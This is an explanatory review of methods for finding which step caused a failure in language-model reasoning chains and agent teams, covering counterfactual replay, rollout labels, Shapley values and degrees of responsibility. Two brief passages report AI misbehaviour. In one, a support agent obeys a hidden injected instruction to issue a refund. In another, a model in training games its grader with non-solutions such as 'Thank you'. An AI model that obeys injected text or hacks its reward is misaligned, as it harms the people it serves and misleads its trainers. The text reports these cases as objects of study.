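Version B has no check, and nothing the model would normally do later leads it back to the multiplication. Failure is therefore inevitable from step 1, unless a later error happens to cancel the slip. The last-recoverable rule gives step 1 here too. The misread price does not affect this result, even though it would have made the answer wrong by itself.

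The word "feasible" is hard to apply to language models. Suppose the model in version A has a 2% chance of noticing the slip as it writes its final answer. If that counts as feasible, failure is not inevitable until the model has given the answer, and the faulty step moves from step 4 to step 5. A model almost always has some small chance of noticing an earlier mistake, so the rule needs a minimum probability that counts as feasible, and Chen and colleagues do not give one.

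They do say that a later agent is blamed only if it was explicitly responsible for checking. This makes the rule easier to apply to a team with a designated verifier, but their formula does not include the condition. The condition also makes the verdict depend on the system's design, not only on what would have happened if a step had been different. If two systems produced the same text but only one had a designated verifier, the faulty step could be different in each.

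TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs by three systems, two of which also appear in Who&When. Three annotators labelled the runs independently, then discussed the uncertain cases. Before the discussion, they agreed fairly well, though less about the responsible step than about the responsible agent. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent.

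The benchmark also records what each agent received, including its instructions and the messages it could see, whereas Who&When records only what the agents produced. With the full record, a GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps found 30% of the labelled steps. It found 19% without the inputs, and 17% when the researchers also removed the description of the system. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone. Some disagreements about the faulty step may therefore come from missing information, and a fuller record would settle them.

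Rerunning the system raised the share of faulty steps found only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. A model suggested up to three possible faulty steps, and the researchers changed the input to each one to steer the agent away from the suspected error. They then checked whether the agent behaved as it should over the next three steps. They stopped there because faults in a system's design can spoil a run even after a good correction, and because chance has more influence the longer a run continues. The test could therefore show that an agent's behaviour improved for a while, but not whether the correction would have prevented the failure.

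### The point of commitment

A method by Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, measures how much the outcome still depends on each step. It keeps the earlier steps of a failed run as they were, has the same model produce step *k* again without any correction, and lets the run continue. After many repetitions, it compares how often the run fails with the original failure. In version A, the exact results would be:

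| Step produced again | Steps kept from the failed run | Chance of a wrong answer | Reduction from the original 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 9% | 91 points |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 70 points |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 30% | 70 points |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 30% | 70 points |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | 100% | 0 points |

Steps 2 and 3 contain no error of their own, but regenerating either one reduces failures as much as regenerating the check, because the check comes later and is regenerated too. The same confound affects every early step. If the chain began with a sentence restating the question, regenerating that sentence would reduce failures by 91 points, exactly as much as regenerating the faulty multiplication. The size of the reduction therefore can't show which step matters.

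Shah solves this by choosing the latest step that still has an effect, which he calls the point of commitment. In version A this is step 4, as it is under TraceElephant's rule. In his own example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, and then issues the refund. Producing the refund call again would change nothing because the agent has already decided by then, so the method attributes the error to the decision.

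Because the results come from a limited number of reruns, Shah counts an effect only if its confidence interval excludes zero. Whether an effect meets this threshold depends partly on the number of reruns. Suppose again that the model in version A has a 2% chance of noticing the slip in step 5. In ten reruns from that step, there is an 82% chance that it never does, in which case step 4 remains the point of commitment. A thousand reruns would reveal the small effect and move the point of commitment to step 5.

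Shah tested the method on small artificial models in which he had planted the cause. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as pivotal. The test shows that the method works as intended when the pivotal step is known, but provides little evidence about long runs by real agents. Shah also excludes tools with real side effects. He found that measuring one step at a time exaggerates the total effect when two steps cause a failure only in combination, and he offers a separate method for dividing the credit between them.

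### Whether one convention is enough

The differences between the rules would matter less if everyone used the same one, because researchers could compare their methods on the same task and developers would know where to make a repair. Liao and colleagues adopt the Who&When definition partly to stay compatible with earlier work. Wang and colleagues argue that the decisive error is the most actionable point for repairing a failure.

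A shared set of labels makes comparison easier. The DeFA team ran eight methods on the same failures with the same models, so their results show which methods matched the labels best. Scores from separate papers are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues reached 53.2% on the short logs, slightly more than the 50.0% of Liao and colleagues, but only Wang and colleagues' method uses the correct answer to the original task.

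A high score may also reflect a pattern in the labels. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Naagarajan and Streif of existing test suites, in which always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. The same guess did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step the researchers could confirm by replaying the run. A method that names a different but equally effective correction gets no credit if the benchmark accepts only one step.

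The claim about repair is weaker. In a thousand runs of the model in version A, about 90 will fail, all because of a slip followed by a missed check. A developer using the earliest-error rule would attribute all 90 failures to the multiplication, while one using the last-recoverable rule would attribute them all to the check. A team that used only one of the rules might never consider repairing the other step. Adding up more runs does not remove this bias, because it comes from the rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that totals over many runs are more useful to developers than single verdicts, but their reason is that individual errors in attribution matter less.

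ReplayRCA tests repairs without requiring everyone to name the same step. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the records of 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, and let each model replace one action anywhere in the run. The best model raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo, although the differences between models were too small for a reliable ranking. Many of these failures therefore had at least one step where a single correction was enough. The choice of step also mattered, since a strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was forced to intervene at the last step.

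These results cannot show that the successful corrections were at the earliest error, and Canale and Soulis say they need not have been. The study also excluded failures that the agent did not usually repeat on a fresh attempt, so the results don't cover occasional slips. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. These may have needed more than one correction, or a single correction that no model found.

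## The largest fall in the chance of success

Another way to attribute an error is to blame the step at which the chance of success fell furthest. This requires only a model that can continue the chain and a way to check the final answer, so nobody has to judge whether any step is true.

Let *Vₜ* be the prefix value after step *t*, the model's chance of success from that point, and let *V*₀ be its chance from the question alone. The change at step *t* is

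Δ*ₜ* = *Vₜ* − *Vₜ*₋₁,

and the faulty step is the one where Δ*ₜ* is most negative. Researchers estimate the values by running rollouts after each step.

The changes in a chain add up to its final value minus its starting value. A failed chain ends at 0, so its net fall equals the starting value, however many steps it has. A sentence that only restates the question barely changes the value and gets almost no blame. In Shah's reruns of version A, such a sentence got as much credit as the faulty multiplication, because each of his figures is the prefix value just before the step. Subtracting neighbouring values removes the credit that belongs to later steps.

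Noise in the estimates can produce a large apparent fall when there are many steps to pick from. Suppose the true chance of success stays at 0.5 throughout a chain of 140 steps, and researchers estimate it from 100 rollouts after each step. The largest apparent fall will typically be nearly 0.2.

### One text and two verdicts

In version A of the theatre sum, the slip and the missed check each have a probability of 0.3, so the chance of success starts at 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Suppose a second model is the same except that its check misses 80% of slips.

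| Point in the failed chain | Value if the check misses 30% | Change | Value if the check misses 80% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.91 | | 0.76 | |
| After step 1 (the slip) | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| After steps 2 and 3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 4 (the missed check) | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.20 |
| After step 5 (the answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two failed chains are the same word for word, but the largest fall in the chance of success comes at the check in the first model and at the slip in the second. If *s* is the probability of a slip and *m* is the probability that the check misses it, the slip lowers the chance of success by *m*(1 − *s*) and the missed check lowers it by 1 − *m*. The slip gets more of the blame when *m* is greater than 1/(2 − *s*), which is about 59% here.

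The size of a fall therefore depends on the model as well as the step. Nobody could work it out from the text of the failed run alone, because that text doesn't show what the model would have done in other runs.

The measure therefore detects surprising errors well but habitual ones poorly. If the first model made the same slip every time, its starting value would already be 0.70, and the slip would cause no fall, even though a developer would very much want to know about it. A larger fall also does not mark the better place for a repair. In version A, halving the frequency of either error would prevent the same number of failures, although the fall at the check is more than three times the fall at the slip.

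In version B, the slip takes the value to about 0, so the measure assigns no blame to the misread price, although that error alone was enough to make the answer wrong. In version C, the slip lowers the value and the wrong subtraction raises it to 1, which makes the second error look like the best step in the chain. The measure does better with version D, where every step is true. If the model often includes the hall fee at the end, the value stays high until the closing statement leaves it out. The fall then marks where the omission became final, which a search for the first false step could not find.

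### Labels without human labellers

Researchers first used rollouts as a cheap substitute for human labels. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution *N* times from each step. If *c* of these rollouts reach the correct answer, the step's soft label is *c*/*N*. Its hard label is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

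To test the hard labels, Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four rollouts per step, the automatic labels were right 86% of the time. More rollouts made the labels less accurate, because one lucky rollout is enough for a wrong step to count as right. In version A of the theatre sum, at least one of four rollouts after the slip succeeds 99% of the time, so the slip nearly always gets a good label. With the worse check, the slip gets a good label 59% of the time with four rollouts and 83% with eight.

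Running rollouts after every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute with OmegaPRM, a method that looks for the first error by binary search. It cuts the solution in the middle and runs rollouts from there. If any of them succeeds, it assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first half. In one example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so the method identifies step 7 as the first error. A chain of 64 steps needs about 6 sets of rollouts instead of 64. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels this way.

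In version A, the method would stop at step 4, not at the first error. Rollouts from the middle of the chain usually succeed because the check catches the slip, so the search moves on to later steps. It finds the first step after which no rollout succeeds. The run counts as unrecoverable from that step, but this depends on the number of rollouts. With the worse check, all eight rollouts from the middle fail about 17% of the time. The search then goes back towards step 1, so chance partly determines which step it finds.

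### Whose chance of success

The completer can be a different model from the one that wrote the chain, and the choice affects which step shows the largest fall. If the completer never checks earlier work, the whole fall in version A would occur at the slip. If it always rechecks everything before answering, the chance of success would stay near 1 until the wrong answer was written.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied this choice for training. They argue that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success, rather than for the chance of success after it. Otherwise, a step that lowers the chance by 0.05 from a promising prefix can outrank one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor prefix. But a very capable completer may succeed after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one may fail after both, so the change is close to 0. They recommend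 a completer whose chance of success differs between the steps that the model in training tends to write. The steps that help the completer should also be broadly the same as those that help that model. Such a completer can be weaker than the model in training.

Searches for solutions were over 8% more accurate with graders built on this principle than with a grader of final answers. In reinforcement learning, these graders achieved the same results with about a sixth of the samples. A trainer can choose whichever completer gives the most useful signal, but an investigator who wants to know why a particular system failed should normally use that system as the completer.

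### Why rollout labels locate errors badly

The Qwen team at Alibaba found that many more rollout labels did not make up for their faults. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained graders of the same size on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a grader has to find the first wrong step:

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Average F1 score |
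|---|---|---|
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts (the team's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 |

The team's rollout labels scored higher than the human labels on grade-school problems, 74.0 to 68.2, an exception that the averages don't show. On the hardest collection, the rollout labels scored 19.8 and the human labels 44.3.

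Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to what rollouts measure. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while rollouts estimate whether the model will succeed later. These can differ because the completer may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. Some of the apparent error is therefore a difference in definition. A rollout label that accepts the slip in version A is wrong by ProcessBench's standard but reasonable as an estimate of later success.

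The ranking reversed when the graders were used to choose the best of eight complete solutions. The grader trained on the team's rollouts averaged 65.9% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, though a majority vote did slightly better than both. This test scores each choice by its final answer, so a grader gets credit for choosing a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. Several publicly available graders gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mostly judging the answer.

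The two kinds of label also have to be combined differently to score a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest gives a sensible result. A prefix value, however, already takes account of every earlier step. After the slip in version A, the value is 0.70 for three steps in a row, and multiplying these gives 0.34, although the chance of success is still 0.70. Using the last value alone worked better for graders trained on rollouts.

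To fix this, the team kept only solutions for which the rollouts and a language model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a grader trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team eventually released a 7-billion-parameter grader, trained on a larger filtered set, which scored 73.5.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, correct the labels instead of discarding them. A language model checks whether each successful rollout succeeded by explicitly correcting the step in question, and if so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. This helps with wrong steps that look right. It is harder to identify sound steps that look wrong, because a later failure gives no sign that the earlier step was sound. For these, the researchers train a grader, replace any label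 that differs from the grader's score by more than a set threshold, and train again.

The grader scored 30.4 on ProcessBench with the original rollout labels. The first correction raised the score to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4. Using a larger completer did not remove the need for correction. Measured against human labels, uncorrected labels from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters were less accurate (F1 of 0.55) than those from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion (0.70).

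In version A, the correction would discard every rollout in which the check caught the slip. The estimated value after step 1 would fall from 0.70 to 0, and the slip would count as wrong however good the check was. Xie and colleagues want this result because they think correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not vary with the model. But the corrected label is then a way to find the first wrong step with less human labour, and no longer a measure of the chance of success.

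### Training on the worst step

Trainers have to turn step scores into credit for each step. Reinforcement learning usually does this by addition. If *rᵢ* is the score of step *i*, the credit for step *t* is the sum of the scores from *t* onwards, with a discount γ for later ones:

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + γ*rₜ*₊₁ + γ²*rₜ*₊₂ + …

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that a model can exploit this rule by writing more of the kinds of steps that score well. In their experiments, the model learned to think about how to solve a problem without solving it, and training collapsed after 25 updates. The scores came from a grader trained on PRM800K to judge whether each step is correct. Exact changes in prefix value would be harder to exploit, because without a discount their total depends only on the values at the start and end of the chain.

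Their alternative is to use the minimum. If *w* is the step with the lowest score, then

*Gₜ* = min(*rₜ*, …, *rₙ*) for *t* ≤ *w*, and *Gₜ* = 0 for *t* > *w*.

Steps before the worst one get the same low score because they led to it, and steps after it get nothing. In practice, the researchers weight the scores so that the lowest counts most, much as Jia and colleagues did with error probabilities.

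This rule assumes that a single worst step decides the value of a solution. Suppose a grader gives the three steps of version B scores of −0.8, 0.5 and −0.7. The multiplication slip gets a credit of −0.8, and the misread price, which scored −0.7, gets 0. Correcting the slip would raise the lowest score only to −0.7. Training can still deal with both errors in turn, because the misread price becomes the worst step in any run where the model multiplies correctly.

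The minimum form worked much better than the sum. With scores from the grader alone, one model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 39.5 to 49.3, about the same as with training on correct answers (48.3). Combining the grader's scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Without any correct answers, the model eventually learned to cheat under the minimum form too. By update 270, it was earning high scores with irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", because the grader processed text from left to right and its scores could not take into account that no solution followed.

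These results are weak evidence that real failures have one decisive step. Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation for the stability. A minimum stays within the range of the individual scores, while a sum grows with the number of steps.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build in a different single step. They assume that a failed chain at some point enters a "wrong state", after which it can no longer reach the correct answer. If *h*(*t*) is the probability of entering that state at step *t*, given that the chain has not entered it before, the chance of still being on course is

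*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*)).

The reward for step *t* is log(1 − *h*(*t*)), which equals log *S*(*t*) − log *S*(*t* − 1), so it depends on the ratio of successive chances, not their difference. Applying the same ratio to the prefix values of version A changes the verdict for the worse check. The slip multiplies the chance of success by 0.26 and the missed check multiplies it by 0, so the missed check gets the larger penalty with either model. The choice between subtracting and dividing can therefore also change which step is blamed. The model of a wrong state also rules out recovery, since *S*(*t*) can never rise.

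### Sentences that change the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used rollouts to find which sentences most influence a model's answer. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that began just before it, so the model wrote something in its place.

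If the model simply writes the same thing again, the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore used only replacements whose meaning differed enough from the original, as judged by a standard measure of sentence similarity. They defined the importance of a sentence *S* as

*D*_KL[*p*(answer | *S* replaced) ‖ *p*(answer | *S* kept)],

where *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. This is not the same as a fall in the chance of success. A sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another counts as important, and so does one that rescues the chain.

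Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt, including those where it backtracked, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The same pattern appeared in a second model. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had identified the calculations as the influential steps. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this method misses steps that set up later work, since the calculations may follow almost automatically from a plan.

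In one chain, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied the five digits by four to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit needs only three. The chance of success fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal.

The most influential sentence may be a sensible plan with no error, and a wrong calculation may have little influence because the model would have made the same mistake anyway. The researchers call their work preliminary. They say that it does not fully deal with overdetermination and that they did not formally examine error correction. The estimates of influence are also unreliable for sentences, often calculations, that the model seldom replaces with anything different.

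### Does a wrong start cause failure?

If plans matter so much, early mistakes might do the most damage. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* on 60 competition problems, with 64 chains per problem from each of two small reasoning models. They treated everything before the word "Alternatively" as the first step, then made the model stop there and give an answer. If that answer was wrong, they counted the first step as wrong.

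The researchers dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. For one model, final-answer accuracy was on average 40% lower after a wrong first step, and the other model showed the same pattern. But hard problems make both a wrong first step and a wrong final answer more likely, so the wrong first step may only be a sign of difficulty. To allow for this, the researchers sorted the problems into three groups by how often the model solved them. The gap was still 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest. Differences in difficulty between the groups therefore can't explain the whole gap, but differences within each group may still contribute, because each covers a wide range of difficulty.

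The definition of the first step also weakens the conclusion. These steps can be long, averaging 1,355 tokens in a later part of the study, and one may count as wrong only because the model has not yet reached an answer. The correlation is partly between a model's early answer and its final one.

A second experiment changed the step and kept the problem the same. Liao and colleagues gave the model a correct final write-up as if it were the model's own first step, and in half the cases they changed the stated answer by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in the other. The problem's difficulty cannot explain this fall, so an early error can certainly cause failure. But a complete solution with a false last line is unlike most natural wrong starts, so the result mainly shows that these models often accept an answer they appear to have reached already.

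The third experiment used natural errors. The researchers collected wrong first steps for 53 problems and gave them to eight models to continue. Most models' success rates were between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from the question alone, a difference of two to six problems. The success rate of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not fall. The researchers had kept only steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, which should have made the drops larger.

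These modest losses may seem to contradict the gap of 40%, but the two figures measure different things. Let *p* be the chance that a model's own first step is right, and let *R* and *W* be its chances of success after a right and a wrong one. From the question alone, its chance is *V*₀ = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*, so a wrong first step lowers the value by

*V*₀ − *W* = *p*(*R* − *W*).

If *R* − *W* is 40 points and only a fifth of first steps are right, the fall is 8 points. On hard problems, a model starting from the question often gets the first step wrong anyway, so giving it a wrong one lowers its chance of success only slightly.

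A wrong start can therefore be both a cause of failure and a sign of a hard problem, and the experiments do not show how much of the 40% comes from each. The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, such as saving computation by abandoning chains that start badly, which requires only that a bad start predicts a bad answer. Liao and colleagues also had a process reward model score the first 512 tokens of 64 chains and continued only the best 16. A majority vote among these 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 and used less than 30% of the computation.

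## Shares of blame among several steps

When a failure required more than one mistake, an investigator can divide the blame among several steps instead of choosing one. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. To apply it here, the investigator treats the steps in a chain as the players and divides the blame for the failure among them.

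### The Shapley value

Suppose the players join a group one at a time, and we credit each player with whatever the group gains when that player arrives. The gain may depend on who is already there, so a player's Shapley value is the average gain over all possible orders of joining. For *n* players, player *i* gets

φ*ᵢ* = Σ (|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)).

The sum covers every group *S* without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is what *S* achieves alone. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

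Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, a method for training process reward models, list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we combine two games by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

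### Dividing the failure in version A

In the method Shah calls Causal Agent Replay, the steps in a group *S* stay as they were in the failed run, and the model generates all the other steps again. The value *v*(*S*) is the chance that the new run fails.

In version A of the theatre sum, each mistake has a probability of 0.3. The chance of failure is 0.09 if we hold neither mistake in place, 0.3 if we hold only one, and 1 if we hold both. If we hold the slip in place first, it raises the chance of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.3, and if we add it after the missed check, it raises the chance by 0.70, from 0.3 to 1. The slip's share is the average of the two, 0.455, and the same calculation gives the missed check an equal share. The shares add up to 0.91, which is the difference between this run's failure probability of 1 and the 0.09 we would expect from the model anyway.

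Measuring one step at a time gives a different total. If we keep one mistake and let the model redo only the other step, the chance of failure falls by 0.70, whichever mistake we keep. These two effects add up to 1.40, which is more than the 0.91 to be explained. If we instead add each mistake separately to a fresh run, the chance of failure rises by 0.21 each time, for a total of only 0.42. The other 0.49 of the 0.91 appears only when both mistakes are present. The first calculation counts this joint part twice and the second leaves it out, while the Shapley value gives half of it to each mistake.

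Shah tested his method on an artificial three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total to divide was 0.91, as in version A, so the exact shares are 0.455, 0.455 and 0. The method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. It can therefore calculate Shapley values accurately in a small case, though the test doesn't show that an equal division is the right one.

Longer chains are harder because *n* steps form 2*ⁿ* groups, over a million for 20 steps. Shah therefore randomly samples orders in which steps join a group and pairs each order with its reverse. When a group comes up again, he reruns it instead of reusing the earlier result, because reuse would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

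The equal shares in version A depend on the two mistakes being equally common. If *s* is the chance of a slip and *m* is the chance that the check misses it, the shares are

½(1 − *s*)(1 + *m*) for the slip and ½(1 − *m*)(1 + *s*) for the missed check.

The slip gets more blame whenever *m* is greater than *s*, so the rarer mistake always gets the larger share. With the worse check from the previous section, which misses 80% of slips, the slip gets 0.63 and the missed check 0.13. As with changes in prefix value, a mistake the model makes every time gets no blame.

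For versions B and C, we can use a simpler calculation that treats every step outside the group as correct. In version B, either error alone makes the answer wrong, so the first one added to the group gets all the blame, and each error's average share is ½. Version A also gives ½ and ½ under this calculation, because the second error added gets all the blame. The Shapley value therefore does not distinguish two errors that were both needed from two that were each enough, although correcting one error fixes the answer in version A but not in version B. In version C, the first error added makes the answer wrong and the second makes it right again, so each error's average share is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, the same as for a step that has no effect on the answer.

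### Letting steps join only in the order written

The Shapley value considers orders in which a check comes before the multiplication that it checks. Bao and colleagues object that reasoning steps are not interchangeable, since each step depends on the text before it. They prove that if the only permitted order is the one in which the model wrote the steps, the credit for step *t* is

φ*ₜ* = *v*(*Pₜ*) − *v*(*Pₜ*₋₁),

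where *Pₜ* is the prefix ending at step *t*. The proof is short. With one permitted order there is nothing to average, and the steps that come before step *t* are simply the previous prefix. The credit is therefore the change in prefix value, which the previous section used to find the largest fall in the chance of success.

In version A, this rule assigns 0.21 to the slip and 0.70 to the missed check. We now have four ways to treat the same two mistakes, and they differ only in what happens to the joint part:

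| Rule | Slip | Missed check | Total | Who gets the joint 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each mistake to a fresh run | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Neither |
| Redo one step and keep the other mistake | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 | Both, in full |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 | Half each |
| Written order only | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 | The later mistake |

The written-order rule satisfies versions of efficiency, dummy and additivity, but not symmetry. The two mistakes in version A add the same amount to every group, but the check gets more than three times as much blame only because it comes later.

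There is a good argument for respecting the order of the steps. Suppose we keep the text of step 3, which is 150 × £8 = £1,200, and let the model redo the multiplication in step 1 correctly. The answer could still be £1,200, and step 3 would look like a separate cause, although it only used the number it was given. Our calculation avoided this only because we kept the two mistakes in place and let steps 2 and 3 follow from them. In a long chain, many groups of steps would be inconsistent in this way.

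On the other hand, it makes sense to ask what a careless check would add to a run in which the model has not yet multiplied anything. The check's chance of missing a slip doesn't depend on whether there is one, so there is no obvious reason to assign all of the joint part to the later mistake.

I don't think either division is correct. The written order shows when failure became more likely, and the average over orders measures how much each mistake adds to the chance of failure when we ignore timing. Neither shows which mistake to repair, because halving the frequency of either one would prevent the same number of failures, however unequal the shares are.

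Bao and colleagues avoid the written-order rule because small errors in two neighbouring prefix values can reverse the sign of the difference between them. Instead, they represent each step as a list of numbers and train a small model to predict from the whole chain whether its answer is right. They move all the steps gradually from an empty baseline to their actual values and add up how much of the change in the prediction comes from each step. This method is a continuous relative of the Shapley value, and its shares also add up to the total.

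On ProcessBench, a grader trained on these shares scored 50.2, compared with 35.5 for one trained on changes in prefix value. Two refinements raised the score to 60.0. The grader was trained only on whether each share was positive or negative, and ProcessBench does not test how blame should be divided. The result is therefore evidence that the shares make better training labels, but it provides little evidence on whether their sizes are right.

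### Shares as rewards for training

Trainers have a practical reason to divide credit among steps, because a model learns slowly when it gets one reward for a long piece of work. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, start from a completed run. They replace some of its actions with ones from a baseline policy, keep the random events the same where they can, and measure how the reward changes. Each action's share of the credit is its Shapley value.

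One of their tests separates skill from luck. The first of 100 actions leads either to a branch where the last action determines the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit on the second branch. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the rewards, their method learned the task more reliably than all its competitors, but without the added noise several competitors did as well or better.

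In another test, the agent had to make as many as 25 correct choices in a row while passing up a small immediate reward. The other methods had all failed by 15 choices. The new method still worked on longer chains, but only when the researchers also had it replay the most important parts of earlier runs. These are small artificial environments, and the results may not carry over to language models.

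A third example shows how much the shares depend on the baseline. An agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If we compare this run with an agent that acts at random, every step gets nearly equal credit, because a random agent would probably get any of them wrong. If we compare the same run with an agent that already knows how to walk towards the goal, the steps after the door get almost no credit, and nearly all of it goes to the key, the door and the part of the route that the second agent could not have managed. Similarly, the slip in the theatre sum gets half the blame if we compare the model with one that makes no mistakes, and none if we compare it with one that always makes that slip.

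*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score that a reward model gives to a whole text among the players, which are its words, phrases or sentences. The researchers remove a player by replacing it with blank spaces. In a film review, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" gets negative credit and "powerful" gets positive. To save computation, they treat distant parts of the text as blocks, which reduces the number of groups to score for *n* players from 2*ⁿ* to closer to *n*².

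Models trained on these shares earned higher average rewards than models that got the whole reward at the end: 9.27 versus 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 versus 1.60 for summaries, and 7.31 versus 6.93 for following instructions. A language model judge preferred the summaries from the model trained on shares 61% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also prove that dividing the reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. This holds for any division that adds up to the original reward, including an even spread over every word, so it doesn't favour the Shapley value. The advantage of Shapley shares is that the model learns more from them. In their experiments, Shapley shares did better than an even spread on all three tasks.

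The method is hard to apply to the theatre sum because the reward model must be able to score a text with pieces missing. A program that checks only the final answer cannot usefully score "170 − 20 = 150" surrounded by blanks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for mathematical reasoning.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using Shapley values only for successful runs by teams of agents. A failed run scores 0, which leaves no credit to divide, so they instead look for the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. They have not tested the proposal. Shah's method can divide the blame for a failed run because it measures how much the chance of failure rose.

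### Degrees of responsibility

Another approach grades each cause without dividing anything. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five of the winning votes would have to change sides before any other vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 5 to 4, every winning vote is already decisive and each voter has a degree of 1.

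In version B of the theatre sum, correcting the slip makes no difference unless we also correct the misread price. That is one other change, so *k* = 1 and each mistake has a degree of 1/2. In version A, correcting either mistake is enough, so *k* = 0 and each has a degree of 1. This measure therefore distinguishes the two versions, which the Shapley value did not.

The degrees have no fixed total, because each one measures how close the outcome came to depending on one cause. They add up to 2 in version A and 1 in version B. The winning votes' degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 5 in the second. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, her degree is 1/2 and his is 0, so the total is 1/2.

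Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores some differences, however. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, in which players 1 and 3 are responsible together and so are players 2 and 3. Each player has a degree of 1/2, even though only player 3 belongs to both pairs. If a group makes a difference only when it includes one of these pairs, the Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. But Shapley shares can only be used to compare players within one situation, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their degrees to be comparable between situations.

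Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what someone knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. Similarly, an agent that relied on a false but credible web page could be fully responsible for a failure but deserve little blame.

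Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use degrees of responsibility to investigate failures in teams of agents and robots. They state that the degrees "need not sum to one". Two commands that were each enough to cause an accident get 1/2 each. Before reporting a cause, their system reruns the incident without it to confirm that the outcome would change. The system also records separately whether each agent broke a rule, so an agent can be a cause without being at fault.

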